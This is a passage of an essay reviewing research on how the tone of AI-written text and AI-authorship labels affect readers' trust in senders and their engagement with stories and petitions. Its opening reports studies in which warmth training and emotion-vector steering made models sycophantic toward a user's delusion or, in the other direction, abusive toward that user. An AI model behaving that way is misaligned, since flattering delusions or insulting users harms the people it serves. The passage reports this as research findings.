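Developers write guidelines that describe the answers they want, and raters interpret them. Sofroniew and colleagues summarise the aim as an assistant that is "intelligent, helpful, harmless, and honest". Cheerfulness is not on that list, but a rater might easily find an encouraging answer more helpful than a blunt one. Sofroniew and colleagues add that a model may fill gaps in its instructions with emotional behaviour it learned from human text, without anyone intending it.

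A developer's policy on tone shows what the developer wanted, but proving that the policy caused a model's tone would require training the same model with and without it. Experiments on warmth come close to this, because researchers write down the tone they want and then train for it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes instructions for making answers warmer with caring, personal language and "sincere reassurance and encouragement", but without emojis or unnecessary greetings.

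Training for warmth made the models less reliable and more sycophantic. The instructions also required every factual detail to stay unchanged, so the training was not meant to teach errors. Instead, learning to sound caring seems to also make a model more likely to agree.

Sofroniew and colleagues found the same link more directly, by strengthening or weakening an emotion vector while Claude was writing. Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the replies more sycophantic. Weakening them made the replies less sycophantic but harsher, with more needless criticism.

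In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Claude's normal reply politely explained coincidence and suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness. Strengthening "loving" made Claude encourage the delusion and advise, "Instead of fearing your gift, perhaps paint with intention." Weakening "loving" made it reject the idea more bluntly than usual. Weakening "calm" made it swear at the user, say they were having a breakdown and tell them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

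## Does the tone make readers believe a text, or its sender, less?

Most experiments on trust in AI writing reveal little about tone, because they change what readers know about the author and keep the wording the same. In these experiments, people usually trust the sender of a personal message less once they learn that AI wrote it. When nobody mentions AI, readers seem to trust senders who used it at least as much as senders who didn't. The survey of US adults showed that many people find AI writing artificially cheerful, but a reader can find a text too cheerful and still believe it.

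### Tone, suspicion and labels

Suppose the baker apologises to a customer for delivering a wedding cake late, and an AI tool makes her apology gush. The customer might dislike gushing apologies whoever writes them, which would be an effect of tone. The gushing might also make the customer suspect that AI wrote the email, and that suspicion might lower trust. Or the email might carry a label stating that AI helped to write it, which could lower trust whatever the tone.

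A single experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would write the apology in two tones, with the same facts, the same admission of fault, the same refund and about the same length. They would tell some readers that the baker wrote it, tell others that AI wrote it and tell the rest nothing. Here are some invented results, as average trust in the baker from 1 to 7:

| | Told the baker wrote it | Told nothing | Told AI wrote it |
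|---|---|---|---|
| Plain apology | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Gushing apology | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Readers who believe the baker wrote the email have no reason to suspect AI, so the 0.3-point fall in the first column comes from tone alone. Among readers who know nothing about the author, the fall is 0.7 points, and the extra 0.4 comes from the suspicion of AI that the gushing tone raises. For the plain apology, the label lowers the rating by a full point. A third version, without the emotion, would test flatness in the same way. The researchers should ask about AI only after readers have rated the baker, because the question can make people suspicious.

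Existing studies each fill in only part of such a table. Most of them compare labels on a single wording.

### Readers who know nothing about the author

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of unlabelled AI writing. In the summer of 2025, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's paragraph, a few bullet points or just a rating of how much the person agreed with the proposal. Participants could edit the AI version, but did so only 23% of the time.

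Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs and their writers without knowing that AI was involved. The table shows how much higher or lower the AI-assisted versions scored on some of the 100-point scales.

| Readers' impression | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Extreme in opinion | +4.5 |
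| Excited | +4.2 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

These ratings show a positivity bias without relying on a word list or a classifier. They also show that a calmer tone doesn't always mean a milder opinion, since the writers seemed both less angry and more extreme.

The more positive tone did not reduce readers' trust in the writers. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 new readers 20p per round and let them pass any amount to the writer of a paragraph. The writer would receive three times that amount and could return some of it, so passing on more showed more trust. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average. In a separate test with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs also changed opinions more, by 1.41 points out of 100.

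Optimism may not explain the extra trust, because the AI versions gained far more in informativeness than in optimism, and their writers also seemed better educated and richer. The AI versions' advantage in the money game was 2.49p where AI had changed readers' impressions a lot and 0.58p where it had changed them little. However, Röttger and colleagues averaged the change over 20 impressions, so the most altered paragraphs may have gained the most information. AI also changed impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak, so part of the larger advantage may reflect poor human paragraphs. The game also measures whether readers expect a stranger to share money, not whether they believe what the stranger wrote.

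One of their follow-up experiments shows why tone is hard to isolate. They generated several AI drafts and chose the one predicted to distort the writer's opinion least. This roughly halved the increase in perceived extremity, but it also cut the gains in confidence and clarity by more than a quarter. Making a text less upbeat may likewise make it seem less clear or confident, so a test of tone has to measure those impressions too.

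An older experiment by Jess Hohenstein, Malte Jung and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2023, did vary tone directly. It tested "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that a messaging app offers. Pairs of people chatted with Google's own suggestions, positive suggestions, negative suggestions or none. According to TechSpot, conversations with Google's suggestions or the positive ones were more upbeat than the others. Dolan (2023), in *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy*, reports that people also saw each other more positively when they used the tool, but judged a partner more harshly if they suspected the partner of using it.

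The positive suggestions may have changed what people said as well as how they said it, since "Great idea!" agrees with a proposal and a negative reply may reject it. The result for suspicion is also hard to interpret because people formed their own suspicions, and someone who already found a partner cold might have been quicker to suspect a machine. The study is mainly of historical interest now that people can have a model write the whole message.

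A chatbot's style can raise trust even when people know they are talking to a machine. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a Penn State experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". This is evidence about style in general, since a conversational answer isn't necessarily positive, but it counts against the idea that readers automatically discount a friendly manner when it comes from AI.

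### Does AI writing arouse suspicion?

An upbeat tone can hurt a sender by raising suspicion of AI use only if readers think of AI at all. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) tested whether they do. In November 2024, 647 Americans imagined receiving an email from Alex. It was a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a job as a nanny, a cover letter from a data analyst or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four. The participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness and intelligence. The table gives the average impression, where 0 is the average across all participants and the unit is roughly one standard deviation.

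| What participants knew | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or AI could have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who knew nothing about who wrote the message rated its sender, Alex, as highly as those who believed that Alex wrote every word. Those who learned that AI wrote it rated Alex much lower (the disclosure penalty), and some called Alex lazy and insincere.

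Zhu and Molnar also worked out how likely the uncertain group thought it was that AI had written the email. They assumed that an uncertain reader's impression is an average of the two certain ones, weighted by probability:

uncertain impression = (1 − p) × human impression + p × AI impression

Here p is the probability that AI wrote the message. Rearranging gives p = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94), or about 0.2. The reported figure, calculated from unrounded values, is 19.4%. The same calculation for people who knew nothing gives a probability of about zero.

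They argue that even the uncertain group was too generous to Alex, because 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But 46% is a share of people, and the right comparison is with the share of messages. Someone who used AI once in that time may have written dozens of other messages without it. One in five could therefore be about right or even too high, though the near-zero figure for people who knew nothing is harder to defend.

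The result means that ChatGPT's ordinary style did not make readers suspicious enough to think less of the sender. It can't show whether the style directly affected their opinion, because everyone read the same four emails. Plainer versions might have earned Alex more trust in every group.

A later version of the work, which Molnar summarises for the University of Michigan, used two experiments with more than 1,300 people and again found that most did not consider whether AI had been used unless prompted. Molnar explains in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* that people who used AI at least every other day judged disclosed AI use slightly less harshly than others did, but were no more suspicious when they knew nothing about the author.

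People answer differently when a researcher brings up AI use. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports that people greatly overestimate how much others rely on AI compared with themselves. Someone can hold that belief in general without applying it to the email they are reading.

A reminder that people use AI in conversation can be enough to make readers doubt a message's sincerity. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까* ("Why do people sense less sincerity in an apology written with AI?"), describes two experiments that Cao and Li published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in October 2026. The participants, mostly Chinese students aged 18 to 24, played a teacher who receives an apology (546 people) or a letter of thanks (561 people). Some first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday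 conversation. This made them more suspicious of a later message, even though it showed no sign of AI, and their suspicion made the message seem less sincere. In the experiment on thanks, the suspicion also made them less willing to return the kindness.

Cao and Li call this a sequential replicant effect. The name builds on an earlier finding, the "Replicant Effect", which *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes as a loss of trust when readers believe that some of the texts around them come from AI and others don't. If Cao and Li are right, readers may become more suspicious as AI writing becomes more familiar, and an upbeat tone could then hurt a sender's credibility more than it did in 2024. Neither of Cao and Li's experiments tested this, because they varied the reminder and the signs of AI but not the tone.

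### How a label weakens an apology

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) give the best explanation of the disclosure penalty for personal messages in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. They tested two possibilities in two studies with 399 people in total. An AI label might make any sender look cold and calculating. Or it might reduce the message's diagnosticity, meaning how strongly it shows what the sender is like. A label should then hurt people who send kind messages and help people who send unkind ones.

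In both studies, participants imagined organising a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John. In the first, with 119 people, the plan attracted harsh criticism and John sent a message that either apologised or blamed the participant. For half of the participants, the message ended with a note that AI had helped to write parts of it. Each person then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to write as John did, and how likely a cold person would be to do so. The two ratings give a score called signal validity:

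signal validity for warmth = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

In an example from Khadpe and colleagues, someone rates how likely a person is to steal from a roommate's wallet. If the rating is 1 for an honest person and 6 for a dishonest person, the theft's signal validity for honesty is 1 / (1 + 6), or about 0.14. A score near 1 suggests that the person has the trait, and a score near 0 suggests the opposite. At 0.5, the behaviour reveals nothing about the trait, because both kinds of people are equally likely to do it.

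John's apology had an average rating of 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, a statistically significant fall. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, a warm person was three times as likely as a cold one to send the unlabeled apology, while the labeled apology gave no evidence of whether the sender was warm or cold. The average for the message of blame rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, but this rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

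The second study, with 280 people, added a message of thanks and a boast. Participants directly rated how warm John seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

Without labels, the version of John who seemed kindest scored 1.75 points higher than the one who seemed coldest. With labels, the gap shrank to 0.54 points. Only the scores for the thanks and the apology fell, whereas a general penalty for labelled text would have lowered all four.

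The evidence is much stronger for kind messages than for unkind ones. The small rises for the boast and the blame were not statistically significant, and the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.3 to a rise of 0.6 or more. Both messages were also rather mild and left John near the middle of the scale, so a label could do little to make him seem less cold. A cruel message would be a better test.

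Labels also made John seem less competent, lowering his score from 4.70 to 4.09 across all the messages. This part of the penalty does look general, and it fits the reasons people gave for John's use of AI. The most common reason, with 73 of 145 mentions, was that John needed help finding the right words. Another 30 mentions concerned the sensitive subject, 22 a lack of time and 11 laziness, while only nine suggested that John didn't care.

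GPT-4 wrote all of John's messages, including those without a label, and each kind of message had a single wording, so the studies measure only the effect of labels. The apology and the blame differ in content as well as valence.

An AI label can lower trust in a sender without changing how the message sounds. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found that believing AI had helped with a text message did not change the tone people perceived in it. The customer might therefore agree that the baker's apology sounds warm but still doubt the baker's warmth.

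### Do people doubt warm messages more than hostile ones?

On 3 December 2026, the Michigan radio station WEMU reported that University of Michigan researchers had found that readers doubt the authenticity of AI-written messages more when the messages are positive than when they are negative (Dunn, 2026, *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*). This result seems to conflict with the idea that labels weaken both kinds of message.

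The two findings are compatible because a label can weaken both kinds of message, as Khadpe and colleagues argue, without weakening them equally. In their first study, the label's effect was 0.25 for the apology and 0.11 for the blame. In their second, it lowered warmth by 0.83 points for the thanks and 1.08 for the apology, and made no clear difference to the boast or the blame. So their participants, too, discounted the positive messages more.

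The findings would conflict if people took a hostile message exactly as seriously with AI as without it. AI would then not have weakened the evidence of coldness, and half of the diagnosticity explanation would be wrong. The data could still be consistent with that result, because the shift for blame was not significant by itself.

Readers who know that AI worded a message may doubt its sincerity more if it is warm than if it is angry. People have obvious reasons to fake gratitude or remorse, and AI makes faking them easy, but few would ask a model to invent anger they don't feel. A reader may therefore believe that an AI-worded complaint expresses real anger, and think no worse of the person who sent it.

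The Michigan result's implications for tone depend on whether readers knew that AI had written the messages. If they knew, it shows that an AI label harms positive messages more than negative ones. If they didn't, it suggests that positive wording itself makes readers doubtful, which would be the suspicion effect in the invented table. In either case, positive and negative messages usually differ in content as well as tone, so to test tone alone, researchers would have to give readers the same complaint in a cheerful version and an angry one.

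### How much help, and with what?

Labels do more harm when they suggest that AI did more of the writing. Lee reports that in Cao and Li's experiments, the apology and the thanks came with a clear sign of AI involvement, an ambiguous one or none. The clearer the sign, the less sincere the message seemed. The signs accounted for about 14% of the variation in perceived sincerity for apologies and 9% for thanks, after controlling for the other factors the researchers varied. Those are medium to large effects for this kind of study, but the participants were young people playing a role, and the senders were not their own friends or relatives.

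Managers face a similar penalty. *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which employees generally found AI-assisted emails polished and professional, but saw managers who relied heavily on AI as less sincere, less caring and less competent. Their praise for the emails suggests that the wording did not cause the lower opinion of the managers.

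*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) comes closer to linking the penalty to style. Readers rated texts and their authors before and after learning how much AI had contributed, and the ratings fell more when AI had contributed more. Ratings of trust, caring and likability fell in particular for messages to another person. In 929 written explanations, some readers complained that the texts lacked authenticity, and others pointed to stylistic features that seemed inhuman. But they gave these reasons after learning about the AI, and people can easily find fault with a phrase once they know its source.

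Small amounts of AI help may do no harm. Lee describes a 2023 study by Glikson and Asscher of apologies in multilingual workplaces, in which AI use made an apology seem less authentic and made people less willing to forgive, but there was no clear penalty when the sender had used only one AI function. Zhu and Molnar, discussing the same study, give translation and grammar correction as examples, both of which leave the sender to decide what to say.

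Some people read AI use as a sign of effort. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most participants said that consulting AI about how to talk to them would show that the person cared about the relationship. One, whose mother had asked a chatbot how to approach her, said she almost cried. A few disagreed and called it perfunctory or a shortcut. All the participants used AI for communication advice themselves, so they may be unusually forgiving. Still, their answers fit the diagnosticity explanation, because spending an hour asking AI how to reach a daughter is better evidence of warmth than generating a thank-you note in ten seconds.

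These findings give senders little reason to disclose that they used AI. Lee cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, and people exposed by someone else lost the most trust. The readers who knew nothing about Alex showed that a sender who says nothing and isn't found out loses no trust.

### Health advice, news and press releases

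An AI label should matter less on nutrition advice than on a personal message, because people read the advice mainly to learn about food, whereas a personal message is partly evidence about its sender. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German online experiment in which labeling a short nutrition text as AI-written made no meaningful difference to how people rated it.

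However, only about 42% of the people who saw the labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source, so many of them had probably missed the label. If the label lowered ratings by half a point among those 42% and had no effect on anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.21. The study would need nearly six times as many participants to detect that as reliably as a half-point drop among everyone. Hedrih's report is good evidence that a small, easily missed note changes little, but weaker evidence that readers don't care whether AI wrote their health advice.

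Comparing readers who noticed the label with those who didn't would not show whether the label changed ratings, because careful readers may rate texts differently anyway. A better experiment would make the label impossible to miss for some randomly chosen readers.

Research on news also gives mixed results. Lee mentions a review of 47 studies of AI authorship in journalism. Disclosing it did not consistently reduce trust in the ten studies that isolated the effect of disclosure.

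The penalty returns when an organisation has to respond to a crisis or failure. University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content* reports that people found a press release about a corporate crisis more credible, and the company more trustworthy, when they believed a human had written it. Similarly, Zhu and Molnar found that a fictitious company's apology for a data breach seemed less sincere and less empathetic when people learned that ChatGPT had helped to write it. Such statements are meant to inform readers and to convince them that the company is sorry, so an AI label can weaken them in the same way as John's apology.

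Readers can also distrust a source and still accept its argument, so a fall in trust doesn't show that they believe the text any less. Khadpe and colleagues cite two studies in which arguments labelled as AI-generated were just as persuasive as those labelled as human, although people generally considered the AI a less trustworthy source.

The wording of a text and the label saying who wrote it can have opposite effects on readers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a study of computer-written news from before large language models. Readers who didn't know the source rated the computer's articles as more credible than the journalists', but readers preferred articles they believed a human had written.

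## Does the tone make a text less engaging?

Readers often rate AI stories at least as highly as human ones, so the tone of AI text evidently doesn't stop people from liking it. It is less clear whether they would like it more in another tone. Two studies compared the tone of stories with readers' responses, and neither found that tone made a clear difference.

Engagement covers absorption, liking and action, and the results differ for each. A reader can be absorbed in a harrowing story without enjoying it, or like a petition without signing it.

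### Readers often like AI stories

In August 2026, *Judgment and Decision Making* published a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026), 1,682 people rated short stories, and the AI stories scored 6% higher on quality and 8% higher on engagement than the human-written ones. The researchers labelled each story as written by a human or an AI, but some of the labels were false. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to AI stories that readers believed humans had written.

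*Bot or not*, which appears to be an earlier version of the work, describes three experiments. In the first, 1,498 adults each read one story written by either a person or ChatGPT. Half were told that a person wrote it and half that ChatGPT did. Readers rated the AI story higher on both quality and absorption, and they also gave higher ratings on both when told that a person wrote the story. In the other two experiments, 905 adults read stories of both kinds and did no better than chance at guessing which was which. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

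The stories in the Villanova study may not have been emotionally flat, so these ratings don't necessarily conflict with the evidence that AI stories are flat. That evidence varies by model, and three of the four assistants that Li and colleagues tested wrote about as many intense sentences as people did, or more.

If the AI stories were flat, other qualities may have made up for it. Weisberg suggests that AI writing is clearer and easier to process, and says that the AI stories usually stated their themes outright. A critic may count that as a fault, but someone reading a story for an online survey may like it. A comparison of whole stories can't separate the effect of clarity from the effect of tone. If clear prose raised the ratings by 10% and a flat tone lowered them by 4%, the comparison would show only that the AI stories were rated about 6% higher.

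### A label lowers ratings of the same words

Some of the dislike of AI fiction comes from knowing that AI was involved, rather than from the writing itself. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 experiments that Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran between March 2023 and June 2024. About 27,000 people rated creative writing by ChatGPT. Those who learned that AI was involved rated identical text 6.2% lower on average and found it less authentic.

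The researchers tried to shrink this penalty by changing a story's point of view, making the AI seem more human and describing the writing as a collaboration, but none of these worked reliably. According to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, the first five experiments used poems and short stories to test whether the content of the writing affected the penalty.

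The AI label lowered ratings by about as much as AI stories outscored human ones on quality in the Villanova study (6%). If both figures held for the same stories, readers would rate an AI story labeled as AI about as highly as a human story labeled as human. The studies used different texts and probably different scales, so this comparison is rough. But it shows how a reader could sincerely call AI fiction poor and still prefer it when they don't know who wrote it.

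People who rate a story lower don't always spend less time or money on it. In *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories*, Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown and gave it to more than 650 people. They told half of them that AI had written it and the other half that Brown had. The AI label lowered the ratings participants gave after reading the first half of the story, but those told that AI wrote it spent as much money and reading time on it as those told that Brown did.

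### Did a positive tone make stories less absorbing?

Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, measured both the tone of stories and readers' responses to them. They asked 100 German students each to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) also wrote a story on each subject. The researchers measured the language with LIWC, the word-counting program. Then 380 other people each read one story, and the researchers didn't mention AI until the end.

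| | Students' stories | ChatGPT's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion, share of words | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| Negative emotion, share of words | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Personal pronouns, share of words | 11.4% | 8.9% |
| Average length in words | 406 | 318 |
| Absorption, from 1 to 7 | 4.90 | 4.65 |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 7 | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| Appreciation, from 1 to 7 | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Novelty, from 1 to 7 | 3.99 | 4.08 |

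ChatGPT's stories were more positive and slightly less absorbing, but readers enjoyed and appreciated them just as much. Appreciation here means finding a story thought-provoking or meaningful. The gap in absorption was about a fifth of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

Appel and colleagues used mediation analysis to find out what caused the gap. This method multiplies the difference in a feature between the two groups of stories by the feature's apparent effect on absorption. ChatGPT's stories had 2.55 percentage points fewer personal pronouns, and each additional percentage point was associated with an absorption score about 0.07 higher. Pronouns therefore account for about 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap.

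The same calculation for positive emotion gave 0.05 points, which was not significantly different from zero. This is some evidence that cheerfulness did not cause the gap, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from an effect that would explain almost three-quarters of the gap to a small effect in the opposite direction.

The result for pronouns is also open to doubt. First-person words such as "I" and "my" made up 2.8% of the students' words but only 0.2% of ChatGPT's, so the students probably told far more stories in the first person. Such stories may be more absorbing for reasons besides their pronouns. Length is another possible cause, and its effect is very hard to separate from that of the author because almost every student story was longer than almost every ChatGPT story.

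Appel and colleagues did not test whether flatness makes stories less absorbing. They cite research suggesting that shifts between positive and negative feeling draw readers in, but they counted emotional words over whole stories, which does not measure those shifts. A comedy with a punchline in every passage, for example, could contain many emotional words and no shifts.

Readers who thought AI had written their story reported slightly less absorption (correlation −0.18) and enjoyment (−0.13). Their suspicion may have reduced both. But they answered the question about AI last, so some may instead have suspected AI because the story bored them.

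A more direct test is to change a story's tone while keeping its plot. In an experiment described in University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?*, ChatGPT wrote a short story, and the researchers made a second version with a warmer tone by adding metaphors, similes and vivid imagery. They also told some readers that the author was a person and others that it was a bot.

*Do People Like Scripts Written by Humans or AI Better*, from the Institute for Public Relations, reports a May 2023 study of 260 US adults. The human-written and AI-written versions did not differ in how well people understood the story, how closely they paid attention or how emotionally engaged they were. However, people enjoyed a story more when they thought a person had written it.

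The experiment used a single story, and metaphors can make prose more vivid without making it more positive or more emotionally varied. The experiment was also small. If 130 people read each version, it would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Appel and colleagues found in absorption.

### What puts expert readers off

University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Paramveer Dhillon and colleagues. When AI wrote from simple instructions, writing experts judged that people wrote better stories, though many everyday readers preferred the AI's. After the researchers fine-tuned the AI on real authors' books, even the experts often preferred its writing for both style and quality.

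The researchers' analysis suggests that fine-tuning helped by removing stylistic quirks, such as a high density of clichés, that had counted against the earlier versions. AI detectors flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions and 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

This is better evidence that readers dislike stock phrasing than that they dislike positivity. Clichés aren't always positive ("her heart sank like a stone"), and cheerful writing doesn't have to use them. Fine-tuning on a novelist's books would also change other features, such as vocabulary, rhythm and probably emotional range, so the analysis can't show that clichés alone made the difference.

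Other researchers point to monotony of style. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* describes a 2024 study in which people read human and ChatGPT versions of the same stories. Haoran Chu, a co-author of the study, concluded that AI wrote coherently but was still worse than people at writing engaging stories. Researchers writing in Down To Earth attribute the weaker response to AI stories partly to style, which human writers varied more. They suggest asking models for more diverse tones. That advice is plausible, but varying the style would not necessarily widen the range of emotion.

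### An AI writing tool for petitions

The largest study of readers' actions is *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. The petition website Change.org added a tool that turns a short description of a cause into a full draft. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got it in October 2023. Australians got it about eleven weeks later for unrelated logistical reasons, which created a natural experiment.

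The researchers compared the change in the first three countries with the change in Australia over the same weeks, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if the share of successful petitions fell by eight percentage points in the countries with the tool and by three in Australia, the estimated effect would be minus five points. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries equally, such as the season. It assumes that without the tool, the countries would have followed similar trends, as they had before it arrived.

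By mid-December, the researchers' detector classified 68% of petitions in the countries with the tool as AI-written, compared with 28% in Australia. The Australian figure includes false alarms and text from other AI tools. The table shows the effects of access to the tool on all petitions, whether or not their writers used it.

| | Before the tool | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words |
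| Median reading level | US grade 8 | +1.5 grades |
| Variety of vocabulary, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| Similarity between petitions, from −1 to 1 | 0.24 | +0.06 |
| Petitions with at least 10 signatures | 39% | −5.3 points |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points |

Petitions became longer, more complex and more similar to each other. The most common verbs in their titles had been short ones such as "stop" and "let", but the share of titles using "implement" rose from less than 1% to between 4% and 5%. Titles also became slightly less concrete.

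The tool did not bring petitions more support, but whether it reduced their support is less certain. The fall in comments was not statistically significant. The fall in signatures was significant in the main analysis, but not when the researchers clustered the standard errors by country, a method that is unreliable with only four countries. An analysis that adjusted for differences between the petitions and their writers found no clear change in either direction.

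People who had written petitions before did not benefit either. Among those who gained access to the tool between their first and second petitions, the share receiving a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. The researchers link this drop to AI, but second petitions generally did worse than first ones. The odds of a comment fell by 25% for these writers, 18% for those who had the tool for neither petition and 34% for those who had it for both. The differences between these falls were not statistically significant.

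Poor writing doesn't explain why the public did not sign the new petitions more often. Fourteen graduate students rated a sample of 417 petitions from 1 to 5. The average score for writing quality rose from 2.73 before the tool to 3.43 after it, and the average for persuasiveness rose from 2.46 to 3.12.

### Did the petitions' tone cost them signatures?

The rise in positive sentiment and fall in neutral sentiment mentioned earlier come from a separate comparison of petitions from before the tool with petitions from 2024. All four countries had the tool by then, so none could serve as a control. The signature results come from late 2023, so the researchers measured the changes in tone and support over different months.

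The share of negative sentences in petitions did not rise or fall overall, but more petitions clustered around 10%. Petitions therefore became more alike in how negative they were, which is a kind of flatness across texts, though this may be partly because they were longer. Within petitions, neutral sentiment fell, which is evidence against flatness.

The researchers offer three explanations for why the new petitions did not get more signatures. The petitions may have had better prose but no more substance, since a model lacks the details of a local cause. Readers may have suspected AI, although Change.org did not tell them at the time that a petition might be AI-written. Or writers may have done less to promote their petitions because they felt less attached to text they had barely written.

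The last explanation matters when judging tone by signature counts, because the count depends on how many people see a petition as well as what share of them sign. Suppose the baker starts a petition to save the car park beside her shop. If she sends her own draft to 200 friends and customers and 5% sign, she gets ten signatures. If she sends a more persuasive AI draft to only 100 people and 8% sign, she gets eight, even though a larger share of readers signed.

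The study can't separate these effects because it uses public data, which don't show how many people saw each petition. A platform could separate them by randomly showing visitors a plain or an upbeat version of the same petition and comparing the share who sign. If the two versions made the same case at the same length, any difference would come from tone.

### One text or many

A reader who enjoys one upbeat story may not enjoy the tenth. Most of these experiments can't test this because each person read only one text. Il Foglio reports that participants in the Villanova study read six stories, but someone might read far more than that online in a week.

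Appel and colleagues expected readers' responses to vary less for ChatGPT's stories than for the students', since one model had written them all. They found no significant difference in variation for absorption, enjoyment, appreciation or novelty. But someone who read only one story could not have noticed that it resembled the others. A detail such as a lighthouse keeper called Elias may be charming at first and become tiresome only after it recurs in several stories.

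Researchers could test for fatigue by giving some people ten AI stories and others ten human ones, in random order. If sameness bores readers, ratings should fall faster from the first story to the tenth for the AI stories than for the human ones. Adding a third group that reads AI stories chosen for emotional variety would show whether flatness contributes to the boredom or whether repeated plots and names are enough to cause it.

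Reader fatigue is an unlikely explanation for the petition results, even though the petitions became more alike. The researchers think few people browse the site and most arrive through friends, social media or the news. These readers would rarely see enough petitions to tire of the style.

Widespread AI use may have made good writing a weaker sign of a strong petition. Before the tool was introduced, each extra point of persuasiveness multiplied a petition's odds of receiving a comment by about 2.4, compared with about 1.2 afterwards. The multiplier for writing quality fell from about 1.5 to 0.9, though this change was not statistically significant. A well-written petition used to suggest that someone had worked hard on it and would probably work hard to promote it. Once a tool can produce the same prose from a sentence or two, good writing is much weaker evidence of the writer's commitment,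 much as an AI label made John's apology weaker evidence of his warmth. An experiment with a single petition would not detect this change, because it depends on how other people write their petitions.
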